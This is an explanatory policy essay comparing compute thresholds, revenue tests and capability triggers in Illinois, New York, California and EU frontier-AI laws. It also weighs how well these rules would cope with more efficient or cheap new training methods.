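Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ computing threshold, and revenue above $500 million only adds duties. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold in the same words as California's law. The main new duty is a yearly independent audit, which no other US law requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York has a similar law, and both take effect on 1 January 2027,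 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's definition also requires more than $100 million in computing costs.

A revenue test spares start-ups the heavier duties, but it measures last year's sales. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so LeCun's or Silver's new company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still have only the lighter duties.

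Companies that build on someone else's model raise a different problem. Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that small firms adapting large open models could fall under its definition, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. California's wording is open to dispute because it defines a frontier model by the original training run plus later changes, but a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used". Under the EU's clearer test, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Cursor would easily meet that test, since by its own figures the extra training for Composer 2.5 took more than five times as much computing as the base model.

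Rules based on measured capability don't need to mention a training method. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, tie safeguards to what a model can do in areas such as biological weapons. California requires large developers to have such frameworks and to define the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But each company sets its own levels and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Its tests may also miss some of what a model can do.

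In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the developer as a whole. Such a law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, whether the money goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning or a new method. California has adopted a little of this approach by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. However, these duties apply only once a company has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

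The Commission can also change the EU's threshold and add other indicators as algorithms improve, though it hadn't done either when it published its guidelines in July 2025. California officials have to review the state's definitions every year and deliver their first recommendations by 1 January 2027. They took public comments until June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Any change then needs a vote of the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

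The reviewers must consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell before training that it will apply to them. A definition based on computing power meets these criteria better than one based on capability, because nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists.

### The case for keeping a rough filter

A fixed line goes out of date in two ways. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, near the low end of published estimates. Even at that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in four years. If efficiency tripled every year, the same capability would take about an eightieth as many and fall below the EU's line too. Growing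 budgets also push more models over the line. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Defenders reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter and base decisions about safeguards on further evidence. Nobody can thoroughly test every model, so a filter that is easy to apply is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. To correct mistakes, the EU's version lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models that the filter misses.

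Longer thinking also weakens this defence less than the worked example might suggest. It helps most when the base model is already strong, and strong base models have so far needed a lot of training. Caputo himself expects regulators to still need some form of compute governance, because spending more on computing remains a fairly reliable way to improve a model. The filter is reasonable for these reasons, but California has no way to add models below the line, which is a real weakness.

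### If the next method is cheap

Steven Byrnes expects a change that would make the filter useless. He estimates that training a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 500 times below the EU's threshold and 5,000 times below California's. It is also below 10²³, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a language-generating model as general-purpose. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running.

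The newer triggers wouldn't help much either. A small laboratory could have no revenue and a modest research budget, and nobody would test its model for dangerous capabilities without knowing it existed. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

Governments would have to intervene earlier, while researchers are still experimenting with small models and sharing their results online. Byrnes thinks regulation of that work is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help the people trying to replace them, who can present their work as safer.

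Lawmakers can respond to a new method by writing new rules. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The bill took less than nine months from introduction to enactment.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how the new method develops. If the first working version is a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes expects, as one of his critics suggested, training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's existing threshold, and governments would have some time to react while others made the method more efficient. By Byrnes's own estimate of at most 30 person-years of research, a team of 20 could reach superintelligence within 18 months. That would leave time to pass a law like SB 53, but only if lawmakers acted while the method still looked unimpressive.

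They would also need somebody to tell them about it. California requires incident reports only from frontier developers, so a small laboratory working on a cheap method would not have to report anything.
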